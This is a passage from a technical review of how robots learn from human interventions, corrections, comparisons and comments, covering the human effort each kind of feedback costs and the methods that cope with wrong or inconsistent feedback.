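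People tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost ground for a while, even though its actions just before a takeover were about as good as at other times. On new data, a rule based on recent progress identified 61% of the steps with takeovers, compared with 45% for a rule based on the current action. But more than four in five of the takeovers that the progress rule predicted did not happen. People remain hard to predict, and another 2026 method, GAINS, is designed specifically for inconsistent interventions.

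The study also measured how well people acted once they had control. The shortest way to the goal took 1.91 times as many steps after an average demonstration action as after the best action, and 3.16 times as many after an average takeover action. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than it had started. Depending on the person, the human action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. By this measure, a method that always ranks the person's action higher, as PVP does, would often get the order wrong.

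The main limit on learning from interventions is that a takeover only shows how one person got out of a bad situation. The best behaviour may be a different way out, or avoiding the situation altogether. The person may also be following a different sensible plan from the robot's. If the robot is learning to grasp an object from the left and the person grasps it from the right, copying both can leave the robot undecided between them.

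### Takeovers on real robots

Jianlan Luo and Sergey Levine, who both worked on RLIF, also co-wrote HIL-SERL (2025), the baseline in most later work. It stores demonstrations and takeovers in the memory of a reinforcement learning algorithm, which also receives a reward when a classifier recognises success. The robot learns from the person's actions but can find better ones. HIL-SERL achieved high success rates on a range of real-world manipulation tasks. In the same year, the company Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It improves through experience and human corrections.

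Three methods from 2026 keep the reward for success but change how takeovers guide learning.

Q-OIL encourages the robot to explore what people did. It adds a bonus b to every step the person controls, and prevents the bonus from spreading by using two critics, networks that estimate action values:

- The task critic learns from the task reward alone, with the target r + γQ_task(s′, a′).
- The optimistic critic has the target r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′) on takeover steps. The policy learns from this critic.

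With a single critic, the bonus would spread back to the steps that led to the takeover, and the robot would learn to get into trouble. As takeovers become rarer, fewer steps carry a bonus, and the task reward dominates.

Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people train six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. One person then trained a real robot arm on three tasks, where Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Q-OIL also improved a pretrained vision-language-action model on two tasks for two-armed robots. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70% of attempts, compared with 30%, though each method had only ten attempts at this task.

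Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, pull the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, with a strength that depends on the state. They add this term to the usual loss for the policy, where a is an action from the current policy and λ is a fixed weight:

λ × β(s) × (‖a − a_h‖ − ‖a − a_r‖).

During takeovers, the training target for β(s) is 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a)))). The target is 0.5 when the critic assigns the two actions equal value, and it falls as the value of the robot's action rises above that of the person's. Because the reward for success is only 1, the target mostly stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, so the person's influence weakens but never disappears. In a bell-pressing task, fixing the target at 0.5 left the success rate at 100% but increased the robot's time from 2.4 to 3.0 seconds.

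*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different Luo from the one who led RLIF) changes the critic. It first learns a reference policy and its values from successful human experience. It then penalises the critic for rating the reference action below its learned value, or for rating the robot's last actions before a takeover too highly. The algorithm pushes the robot back towards the reference action only when the robot strays outside a "fence" around actions similar to those people took. Inside the fence, the robot looks for the action with the highest value.

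The next table shows how often real robot arms succeeded without human help after people had trained them. SiLRI is an earlier method that copies people less strictly where their takeovers are uncertain. The new method is OHP-RL in the first three rows and ReF-HIL in the others.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
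| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 87% | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| Unscrew a cap | 77% | 2% | 37% | 100% |
| Assemble a gear | 38% | 7% | 10% | 95% |
| Insert a plug | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Route two cables | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

The table mainly shows how quickly the methods learn. HIL-SERL's low scores don't show that it can't learn these tasks, because the designers of the new methods ran it themselves with limited training. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that it failed to learn within a small training budget. ReF-HIL needed between 18 and 63 minutes of training to reach 90% success on its five tasks. Neither paper gives the number of human operators, and an operator's skill affects every takeover.

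Two further tests address the problem of imperfect recoveries. In the sandbag task, Mo and colleagues had the operator move the robot only away from danger, not towards a good position. SiLRI's success rate fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. In ReF-HIL's cable task, one robot received a penalty for departing from the reference action inside the fence. After about 70 minutes, it succeeded 45% of the time and still needed help, while a robot trained without the penalty succeeded 90% of the time and needed none. The reference policy reached only 65%, so the better robot had improved on the behaviour that people taught it. There was only one training run of each kind.

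## Which kind of feedback costs people the least effort?

ReF-HIL's robot arms learned each task in about an hour or less, but that doesn't tell us how often the operator had to step in or how tiring it was. Papers on human feedback measure cost in at least four ways and often mix them up:

- Environment steps: how many actions the agent takes while it learns.
- Human signals: how many labels, corrections or other messages the person gives.
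- Human minutes: how long the person spends, including watching and waiting.
- Mental load: how hard the person has to think. Researchers usually measure this with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that also covers physical demand, effort and frustration.

If the owner of the coffee robot labels 600 movements at one per second, that takes 600 steps, 600 signals and 10 minutes. Another owner might write three comments in six minutes, after which the robot practises alone for 60,000 steps until it can follow them. The comments require fewer signals and less of the owner's time, but 100 times as many environment steps. Writing them may also be harder work, because the second owner has to think of rules for situations they haven't seen.

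In *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation*, Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) found that agents needed fewer signals when a teacher gave occasional waypoints than when the teacher advised every move. But advice on every move did equally well or better when measured in environment steps. The speed-up of 4 to more than 40 times that Celemin and colleagues reported for corrections counts the robot's attempts, and Torrey and Taylor's advice budgets count signals, so neither measures a person's time.

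### How much can one signal tell the agent?

One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities. A signal with n possible messages carries at most log₂ n bits, and mistakes reduce this. For a right/wrong label with consistency C, the limit is

1 + C log₂ C + (1 − C) log₂(1 − C).

The last column below assumes that each answer is right 80% of the time and that mistaken choices are spread evenly over the other actions.

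| Signal | Possible messages | Limit if always right | Limit if 80% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right/wrong label or comparison | 2 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Choice among 8 actions | 8 | 3 bits | 1.7 bits |
| "Up" or "down" for each of 7 joints | 128 | 7 bits | 1.9 bits |

With seven joints, all seven signs are right only 21% of the time, yet the message can still carry more information than a perfect label. Labels quickly become less informative as teachers become less reliable. At C = 0.55, a label carries at most 0.007 bits, so an agent needs about 140 of them to learn as much as it could from one that is certain to be right.

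### Why the limits do not settle the question

A signal carries the most information it can only if the agent considers every possible message equally likely. If one of a hundred movements is right and the robot tries one at random, there is a 99% chance that the person will label it "wrong". The label then carries 0.08 bits on average instead of 1, while correct advice about which movement to make carries 6.6 bits.

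The person must also be able to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) chooses questions by how much the answer should reveal about the reward, measured as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own. The best questions are therefore ones the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot can't predict. If two routes are equally good, the robot can't predict which one the person will pick, but the person is picking at random, so the uncertainties cancel and the answer gives 0 bits of information about the reward.

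Even informative answers may be about something the robot already knows. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts from demonstrations, which usually convey some features well and neglect others. For example, someone guiding a coffee cup may keep it away from a laptop but forget about a person sitting nearby. The method keeps what the robot learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about the neglected feature, and sets the weights of irrelevant objects close to zero. The robot then asks people to compare paths that differ in the neglected feature.

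Twelve people tried four versions of this. Each version used ten comparisons per task, which could provide at most 10 bits of information. The robot recovered the reward significantly better with the adjusted starting point. Telling people which feature to look at also helped, and each change helped more when combined with the other. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to infer from the demonstrations.

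Whether a demonstration or a comparison reveals more can also depend on how carefully the person chooses. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives an example with a few bold options, which are very good or very bad depending on what the person wants, and many cautious ones that matter less. A careful person will demonstrate the right bold option from the whole list, which reveals more than any comparison. Someone who chooses almost at random will usually demonstrate one of the many cautious options. A comparison between two bold options then reveals more, because the person has to choose between options whose value depends strongly on what they want.

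The limits also don't account for which kind of feedback the person chose to give. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot's path near lava or switch the robot off. A robot that also learned from this choice ruled out more possible rewards than one that learned only from the feedback itself.

A person may need a second or a minute to provide one bit of information, depending on the kind of feedback. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that a choice between two options carries at most one bit but requires the least mental effort. Richer feedback, such as improving a proposed solution, can speed up learning but is harder to give, according to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026).

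### Naming the action or judging it

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared action advice with right/wrong labels in Mountain Car. The teachers were 20 university students with no experience of machine learning, who were given a five-minute introduction that included the best strategy. Ten recommended "left" or "right" for the car's next step, and the other ten agreed or disagreed with the step it had just taken. They had half a second per step, which they could adjust. They stopped when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

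The students who recommended actions were nearly twice as accurate, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also gave advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.04) and on nearly twice the share of available steps (p = 0.11). The researchers counted this last difference as significant by setting the threshold at 0.1146, the exact p-value of another of their results, instead of the usual 0.05.

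Both groups had two keys, so each signal could carry at most 1 bit. But their accuracy differed so much that they carried very different amounts of information. Even if the other signal was always right, the labels can't have been right much more than half the time, so they carried almost no information.

The likely reason is delay. The car should usually keep accelerating in the same direction, so "left" is still good advice if it arrives one step late. An untrained car changes its action often, so a late "wrong" can be applied to a different action. The experiment did not correct for this delay as TAMER does, so it probably understates how much the car can learn from people's labels. Mountain Car also suits action advice unusually well, because a person who knows one simple rule can name the right action almost everywhere.

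The study does not establish which signal takes less effort. People who recommended actions were willing to help for longer, but that also means they did more work. The study also did not compare how well the agents learned. Bignold and colleagues rely on Griffith and colleagues for that comparison, but Griffith and colleagues' experiment gave every method the same right/wrong labels.

### Fewer signals or fewer minutes?

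Watkins and colleagues tested whether occasional advice can replace step-by-step demonstrations. Their agent first learns to follow simple advice such as "head north", then uses that skill to learn what more abstract advice means. A coach then guides the agent through a new task with advice, and the agent trains a policy to copy the resulting behaviour without needing advice.

One study counted each piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward as one "advice unit". In a maze, the best form of advice needed one-eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than one-twentieth as many as reinforcement learning with a reward at every step. This count includes the units used to teach the agent to understand advice, which the savings made up for after four new mazes. When the coach advised every move, advice took about as many units as demonstrations.

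The coach in these tests was a program that made no mistakes, and randomly replacing many of its waypoints with nearby wrong ones hurt performance a lot. Watkins and colleagues also acknowledge that their units of feedback do not all take the same effort to give. Clicking on a waypoint is quick, but a person might struggle to give an accurate numerical reward at every step.

They therefore also gave researchers at Berkeley 30 minutes each to teach an agent to unlock a door in a grid world. With three people per method, the agents that learned from waypoints succeeded slightly less often, and less consistently, than those that learned from demonstrations. Several coaches found the click-and-scroll interface awkward, whereas the people giving demonstrations used familiar arrow keys. The 30 minutes also excluded the time the agents had already spent learning to follow advice from a program.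 The task differed from the maze, so the result doesn't refute the eightfold saving, but it shows that counting signals is a poor substitute for timing people.

### Ten thousand of each

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these comparisons in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. The six kinds were scores, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description gave a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions. Each reward model learned from 10,000 segments of behaviour or 10,000 such groups, and an agent then trained on the learned reward.

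Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Descriptions were also the most robust to errors the researchers added. Moderate errors sometimes improved the behaviour learned from corrections, perhaps because they stopped the reward model from relying too much on tiny differences.

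But 10,000 of each kind of feedback take different amounts of work. If a comparison takes five seconds and correcting a 50-step segment takes a minute, 10,000 comparisons take 14 hours and 10,000 corrections take 167. The descriptions had another advantage, because the program calculated them from the true reward. A person would have to judge how good 10,000 groups of situations are on average, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is hard to collect.

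### Tired arms and slow comparisons

Merker and colleagues compared the workload of 12 people who answered comparisons on a screen with that of 12 people who corrected a real robot arm by guiding it through the motion. The second group came from an earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026). In both studies, the robot told people which feature it was unsure about. The average NASA-TLX ratings were:

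| | Comparisons | Guiding the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Comparisons were clearly less physically demanding, and this was the only statistically significant difference. With groups this small, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference in mental effort. They also did not compare how much the robot learned per minute.

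Comparisons can still be exhausting if there are too many of them. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis how an assistive robot should behave while fetching objects in a kitchen. After watching videos of the robot, each person used three methods in varying order:

- A questionnaire about the robot's settings took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
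- Spoken or typed comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. A language model translated them into rules such as "keep further away when approaching the user".
- Comparisons between every pair of settings would have required 153 answers. People completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes.

At 44 seconds per comparison, the full set would have taken almost two hours. Comments scored better than comparisons on every part of the workload questionnaire. They also scored lower on mental and physical demand than the questionnaire about settings, despite taking two minutes longer. Their effort and frustration scores were slightly higher because of one person who had just finished the comparisons.

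The test put comparisons at a disadvantage because it used every pair, whereas Merker and colleagues asked only ten questions per task. Shankar and colleagues argue that even well-chosen comparisons would tire people with severe impairments, but they did not test this. The participants and three occupational therapists largely approved of the rules that came from the comments. The study did not test whether rules from the other methods would have made the robot behave better.

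Giving scores may take less effort than researchers often assume. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people scored segments of behaviour and generally did not find it difficult. Agents that learned from their scores did only slightly worse than agents that learned from simulated scores.

### Does it help to mix signals?

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains one reward model on all three kinds of feedback. The model learns to score a demonstrated path above slightly distorted copies of it, a corrected segment above the robot's original one, and a preferred path above the alternative.

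They first tested this on a robot arm carrying coffee, with simulated people who gave six inputs per task. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons worked better than six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations or comparisons alone, partly because the robot updated its reward after each correction, so the next one addressed its latest mistake, whereas all the demonstrations came before the first update.

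Fifteen real people then taught a robot arm with this mixed method and three others, again with six inputs each. The mixed method produced better motion than two of the others on every task, and better than all three when the robot had to keep its distance from the person. People did not find giving feedback significantly easier with the mixed method. Six inputs also take different amounts of work if one method requires six full demonstrations and another requires two plus some corrections and comparisons. The whole process took about 10 minutes with the mixed method and over 15 with two of the others, but the extra time went into training the robot's policy.

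If people give several kinds of feedback, the order matters. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that, if people follow its choice model, collecting demonstrations before comparisons gives at least as much information as the reverse order. Demonstrations give the robot a rough idea of the reward, and it can then choose comparisons that address what is still unclear.

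### The evidence side by side

Of the studies that compared kinds of feedback, only one gave real teachers the same number of minutes.

| Study | Teachers | What the researchers kept equal | Equal human time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bignold and colleagues | 20 students | Time allowed per step at the start | No, people stopped when they liked |
| Watkins and colleagues, maze | Simulated | Cost assigned to each signal | Not measured |
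| Watkins and colleagues, grid world | 3 people per method | 30 minutes of teaching | Yes, apart from earlier training by a program |
| Metz and colleagues | Simulated | 10,000 items of each kind | Not measured |
| Mehta and Losey, first test | Simulated | 6 inputs | Not measured |
| Mehta and Losey, second test | 15 people | 6 inputs | No |
| Merker and colleagues | 12 people per method | Explanations of what the robot was unsure about | Not compared |
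| Shankar and colleagues | 10 adults with paralysis | The robot settings in question | No, time was one of the results |

The kind of feedback that takes the least effort depends on the person. Someone who already knows the right move can probably teach more by naming it than by judging moves in real time. A few well-chosen comparisons are better for people who can only recognise good behaviour, and written comments are promising when a person can explain what matters but can't easily move a robot.

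| Signal | What the person must know | Information limit | Measured saving | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | How good the behaviour was | 3.3 bits on a scale of 1 to 10 | None in human time; eight people found it fairly easy | People score equally rewarded behaviour differently |
| Right/wrong label | Whether the last move was good | 1 bit | None; half as accurate as action advice in Mountain Car | Late labels apply to the wrong move |
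| Action advice | What to do next | 3 bits for 8 actions | Waypoints needed 8 times fewer signals than demonstrations, with a simulated coach | The agent may misunderstand it |
| Directional correction | Which way to change the action | 1 bit per dimension | A third as many corrections as a method that also used their size | The size of the change is unknown |
| Absolute correction | The right action or path | Grows with precision | Better than six demonstrations or comparisons, with simulated people | Guiding an arm is physically demanding |
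| Intervention | When to take over and how to recover | Depends on its length and timing | Almost 30% less effort with Q-OIL than with similar methods, for one operator | Someone has to keep watching |
| Written comment | What matters and how to explain it | No fixed limit | 6 minutes, compared with over 30 for comparisons | Software may misread it |
| Comparison | Which attempt is better | 1 bit | Much less physical effort than guiding an arm | Slow when there are many pairs to judge |

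## Which methods cope with wrong or inconsistent feedback?

People who teach robots press the wrong key, misunderstand the task, change their minds and disagree with each other. A correct push can also mislead a robot that cannot represent the reason for it. More feedback solves some of these problems but makes others worse.

| Problem | Example | Effect of more feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The owner presses "wrong" instead of "right" | Slips tend to cancel out |
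| Systematic error | The owner thinks the arm can't reach around the laptop, and always rejects the detour | The robot becomes surer of the mistake |
| Changing standards | The owner praises wide detours at first and criticises them later | Old labels outvote new ones |
| Disagreement | One owner wants a fast route and another a safe one | The robot follows whoever gives more feedback |
| Missing feature | The owner steers the arm away from a sleeping cat, but the robot detects only furniture | The robot keeps changing the wrong weights |

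Suppose each label is right 80% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the majority of five labels on the same move is right 94% of the time. If the owner makes the same mistake every time, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Most tests simulate independent mistakes, which are the easiest to handle. With 45% of its labels wrong, Advise did about as well as an agent without a teacher, and both D-COACH and CLIC learned well from moderately noisy corrections. These results don't show how the methods would do with a teacher who misunderstands the task.

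A long record of labels helps an agent cope with random slips, but it slows the agent's response when the owner's standards change. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that people may praise or criticise the same step depending on what the agent did before. If the owner has labelled the wide detour "right" 20 times and then changes their mind, a running count takes 21 "wrongs" to turn negative, while a count of only the last five labels takes three. But if the owner's labels are 80% accurate, the five-label count will be wrong about 6% of the time, however long the owner teaches.

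Disagreement between people can look like mistakes in their feedback. Suppose ten people share the robot, six want the detour and four don't, and nobody makes a mistake. After ten labels from each, the detour has 60 "rights" and 40 "wrongs", as if one person had been right 60% of the time. With C = 0.6, Advise would calculate odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, that the detour is a good action, although four of the ten people object to it. To detect the disagreement, the robot would have to keep a separate record for each person.

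### What if the agent trusts the teacher too much?

An agent that assumes its teacher is right 95% of the time (C = 0.95) treats one label as odds of 19 to 1. If the true value is 0.7, the odds should be only 2.3 to 1. After two matching labels, the agent is 99.7% sure when it should be 84% sure. The reverse error makes the agent slower to decide. If it assumes 0.7 when the true value is 0.95, it is not 99% sure until the labels on one side outnumber those on the other by six, when a lead of two would have been enough.

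The assumed error rate doesn't always matter, however. SABL, the evidence-based algorithm that learned from dog trainers, takes the trainer's error rate ε as given. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, tested it on simulated trainers with ε set to the true value of 20%. But if SABL ignores silence, each net "right" multiplies an action's probability by (1 − ε)/ε, so any ε below 50% puts the same action first. A wrong ε does harm when an algorithm weighs labels against other evidence, such as the reward in Advise or the silences in I-SABL. I-SABL estimates what a trainer's silence means, but it too assumes the error rate.

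### Accurate advice or frequent advice?

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, measured how accurate action advice has to be. A simulated robot had to wipe both halves of a table and move a cup out of the way. It received a reward of 1 for finishing and a penalty of 0.01 per step. Some mistakes, such as reaching for the cup while holding the sponge, brought a penalty of 1 and ended the attempt. The adviser was a program that had already learned the task. The researchers varied how often it gave advice, how often the advice was right, and how often the robot followed it.

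When a robot received advice on a quarter of its steps and 75–80% of that advice was right, it did about as well as a robot without an adviser. When 95% was right, it did about as well as with perfect advice. Giving advice more often made little difference, and it slightly lowered the reward when only 75% of the advice was right.

This may be because frequent advice gives an obedient robot more chances to be misled. If a task takes ten steps and 20% of the advice is wrong, a robot that always obeys has a 60% chance of finishing without any wrong advice when it is advised on a quarter of the steps. The chance falls to 11% when it is advised on every step. Not every wrong step was fatal in this task, but enough were to cancel out the benefit of the good advice. Robots that obeyed only a quarter of the time did much better than fully obedient ones when advisers were unreliable, but worse when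 advisers were reliable.

The threshold of about 80% depends on how the robot used the advice. It acted on each suggestion immediately, without weighing it against earlier ones. The Advise algorithm instead adds up the labels it receives. With a teacher who was right 80% of the time, it did better than learning alone in both games tested. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) finds that individual methods of using feedback are more likely to fail when the feedback is often wrong, and proposes an algorithm that adapts how it combines them.

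Cruz and colleagues also found that the adviser that earned the most reward was not the best teacher. One potential adviser nearly always took the shorter of two routes through the task and earned a reward of 0.11 per attempt. Another had explored both routes about equally and earned slightly less than zero. Robots learned faster and earned more reward with the second adviser, because the first had no useful knowledge of the states it had never visited. The first adviser's mistakes were concentrated in one part of the task, which a single value of C can't represent.

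### Checking the teacher against the reward

An agent could try to estimate C by asking about the same move twice. A teacher who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, gives the same answer twice 68% of the time. But a teacher who always makes the same mistake also gives the same answer every time and appears perfectly reliable, so the agent needs some other check.

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, use the task's reward. Their algorithm, REPaIR, judges feedback separately for each state and action, since people are often wrong about particular things. Someone who doesn't know how far a robot arm can bend, for example, will misjudge movements near its limits. REPaIR repeats these steps after each attempt:

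1. For every action that received feedback, record R_max, the highest total reward from any attempt that included it.
2. Rescale it to x = (R_max − lowest R_max) / (highest R_max − lowest R_max).
3. Set the trust in praise to x and the trust in criticism to 1 − x.
4. Keep the feedback if the trust is above an upper threshold, reverse it if the trust is below a lower one, and otherwise ignore it.

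Because REPaIR uses the best result, a lucky outcome can mislead it. Suppose the coffee robot once carried the cup over the laptop without spilling and earned 10, while its best detour earned 8 and its worst option never earned more than −100. Going over the laptop then has x = 1, so REPaIR keeps any praise for it and turns the owner's "wrong" into a "right". The simulated test did not reveal this problem because repeating an action there always had the same effect.

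In that test, an agent had to put four objects into one bin and two into another. The teacher was right in a fixed share of states and wrong in the rest. The researchers compared policy shaping plus REPaIR, at C = 0.8, against policy shaping alone at ten values of C between 0.01 and 0.99.

| States with correct feedback | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values of C at which REPaIR did better | 5 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
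| No significant difference | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Values of C at which REPaIR did worse | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Half of the ten C values assume that the teacher is wrong more often than right, so they are easy to outperform when the teacher is perfect. Plain policy shaping did best when C matched the quality of the feedback. REPaIR is therefore mainly useful when the teacher's reliability is unknown. A test on a real robot arm used an object detector as the teacher, which gave bad feedback whenever the arm blocked its view of the cup. REPaIR had the highest average, but with five runs per method the difference was far from significant (p = 0.44).

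REPaIR also needs a correct reward. Without one, or some other independent evidence, an agent can't distinguish a mistaken teacher from one with unusual preferences. If the designer's formula leaves out the laptop, REPaIR will treat the owner's warnings about it as mistakes and reverse them.

### One wrong cut

The cutting method for learning reward weights permanently discards the true weights if a single correction is wrong. If each correction is right 95% of the time, 20 corrections are all correct only 36% of the time.

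Jin and colleagues therefore let the robot average several corrections before each cut. The person can give them all during one run or over several repeats of the same motion. Only the average has to point in the right direction. If the choice is between "further" and "closer", the average of five equally strong pushes follows the majority, which is right 99.9% of the time. Twenty such cuts are all correct 98% of the time, but they take 100 corrections instead of 20. Averaging doesn't fix an error that the person repeats.

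Another option is to never rule out any possible preference completely. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) treats each correction as a noisy measurement and updates the estimate with a Kalman filter, a standard way to combine uncertain measurements. Suppose the robot's estimate of the preferred distance is 20 cm and a correction implies 30 cm. If the two are equally uncertain, the new estimate is 25 cm, with half the variance. A mistaken correction shifts the estimate, but later ones can shift it back. The filter also tracks how uncertain each part of the estimate is, so the robot can ask for corrections where uncertainty is high or avoid situations where that uncertainty matters.

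### Letting the answers vote

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still cuts away possible rewards, but bases each cut on a batch of answers. The person compares pairs of attempts, and each possible reward gets one vote for every answer it agrees with. The designer sets γ, the largest share of answers in a batch that could be wrong. After a batch of N answers, the robot keeps the rewards with at least (1 − γ)N votes, rounded down.

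Suppose the owner wants the cup 30 cm from the laptop. The owner's answers to three comparisons imply that the distance should be more than 15 cm, less than 35 cm and less than 25 cm, and the last answer is a mistake.

| Possible distance | More than 15 cm | Less than 35 cm | Less than 25 cm | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| 20 cm | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 30 cm | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
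| 40 cm | Yes | No | No | 1 |

A robot that requires all three votes keeps only 20 cm, which is wrong. With γ = 1/3, the robot requires two votes and discards only 40 cm. If the owner then compares 20 cm with 30 cm three times and makes one mistake, 30 cm gets two votes and the others get one each, so the robot keeps only 30 cm, which is right.

The method is certain to keep the true reward as long as no batch contains more mistakes than the designer allowed for. In practice, mistakes would be spread unevenly across batches. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, 32% of batches of ten contain more than two mistakes, the most that γ = 0.2 allows. The method would then keep the true reward through ten batches only 2% of the time. Raising γ to 0.5 would increase this to 94%, but each batch would rule out much less.

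Losing the exact reward may not matter much if similar ones remain. In six simulated tasks, a program answered the comparisons and gave some wrong answers in each batch. The next table shows final scores on three of these tasks, as a percentage of the score with the true reward. The standard method fits a reward with the Bradley-Terry model.

| Task | Method | No wrong answers | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
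|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole | Standard | 96% | 68% | 35% | 29% |
| | Voting | 93% | 92% | 88% | 75% |
| Walk | Standard | 94% | 89% | 85% | 59% |
| | Voting | 97% | 93% | 95% | 88% |
| Stand up as a humanoid | Standard | 51% | 41% | 40% | 33% |
| | Voting | 64% | 70% | 56% | 51% |

Voting gave little or no advantage when every answer was right, but it held up much better as mistakes became more common. Xie and colleagues set γ to the true error rate, which favoured voting. In another test, on the walking task with 20% wrong answers, γ = 0.3 worked about as well as the true rate, while γ = 0 did much worse, so a designer who is unsure can safely set γ somewhat too high. The evidence is also weaker because the standard method was not designed for wrong answers, and the researchers tested none of the existing methods that are. The mistakes in the tests were also random, and voting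 can't correct a mistake that most of the answers share.

### Pushes that the robot cannot explain

Sometimes the person's feedback is correct, but the robot's features can't represent it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives the example of an arm whose only adjustable feature is its distance from the table. If a person pushes the arm towards the table, the robot learns the right weight for that feature. If the person turns the mug it is holding upright, an ordinary learner still treats the correction as information about distance. It learns a preference the person doesn't have, and the arm starts to move up and down.

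The proposed solution is to estimate β while the person is pushing the robot to correct it. β is the number in the choice model that describes how reliably a person picks the best option. If some setting of the robot's weights makes the push look sensible, the estimate is high and the robot learns from the push. If no setting does, the estimate is low and the robot changes its weights very little.

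The first version of this idea, in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), significantly reduced unintended learning from irrelevant corrections without making relevant ones less useful. The robot avoids learning the wrong thing, but it still doesn't learn that the person wants the mug upright, and one push is too little data to identify a missing feature among all the possible ones. FERRET addresses this by having people provide examples that teach the robot a new feature.

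A low β is also ambiguous, since a clumsy push and a push for an unknown reason can look the same. A push that the wrong feature explains well is more dangerous. Suppose the owner steers the arm away from the laptop, and the robot can measure its distance from the edge of the desk but can't detect laptops. If the push also moves the arm away from the edge, the robot will be confident that the owner cares about the edge. Methods that look for contradictions also miss this error. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes a cutting method that can detect when its learning has failed because the true weights were never among its options, but it can't detect this failure if the corrections happen to fit a wrong explanation.

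### Takeovers that come late

People who take control of a robot are also inconsistent about when they do it. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second. The second operator's marks differed by more than 3.3 seconds in 13% of cases. Rewatching may have changed when the operators reacted, since they already knew how each video ended, but a live operator would also become familiar with a robot's usual failures.

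Timing can still be useful. Wang and Fitzgerald learned from it by assuming that things get steadily worse before a person steps in. That assumption concerns only the order of moments, which doesn't change if the takeover comes half a second late. RLIF is more sensitive to delay because it puts its whole penalty on the step just before the takeover. If the robot acts ten times a second, a half-second delay moves the penalty five steps later.

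GAINS uses a similar penalty of −1, plus a reward of 10 for success. Its critic predicts a range of possible total rewards after an action, rather than just the average that an ordinary critic predicts. The range includes totals from attempts in which a person stepped in early, late or not at all. When the robot explores, it samples several actions and picks the one whose predicted totals have the highest average over the lower part of the range.

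Suppose one movement always leads to a total of 8, while another leads to 10 four times out of five and to 2 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 8.4. But its average over the worst 70% of outcomes is 7.7, so a robot that compares movements this way chooses the first.

In four simulated tasks, human operators decided when to intervene and a trained program supplied the corrective actions. GAINS clearly outperformed the other methods on the two harder tasks, arranging boxes and straightening a rope, with 94% success on the boxes. On the two easier tasks, a method that relies more on copying did equally well. On real robot arms, GAINS took 35 to 60 minutes to learn to pick up a spoon and to insert a USB plug with over 90% success.

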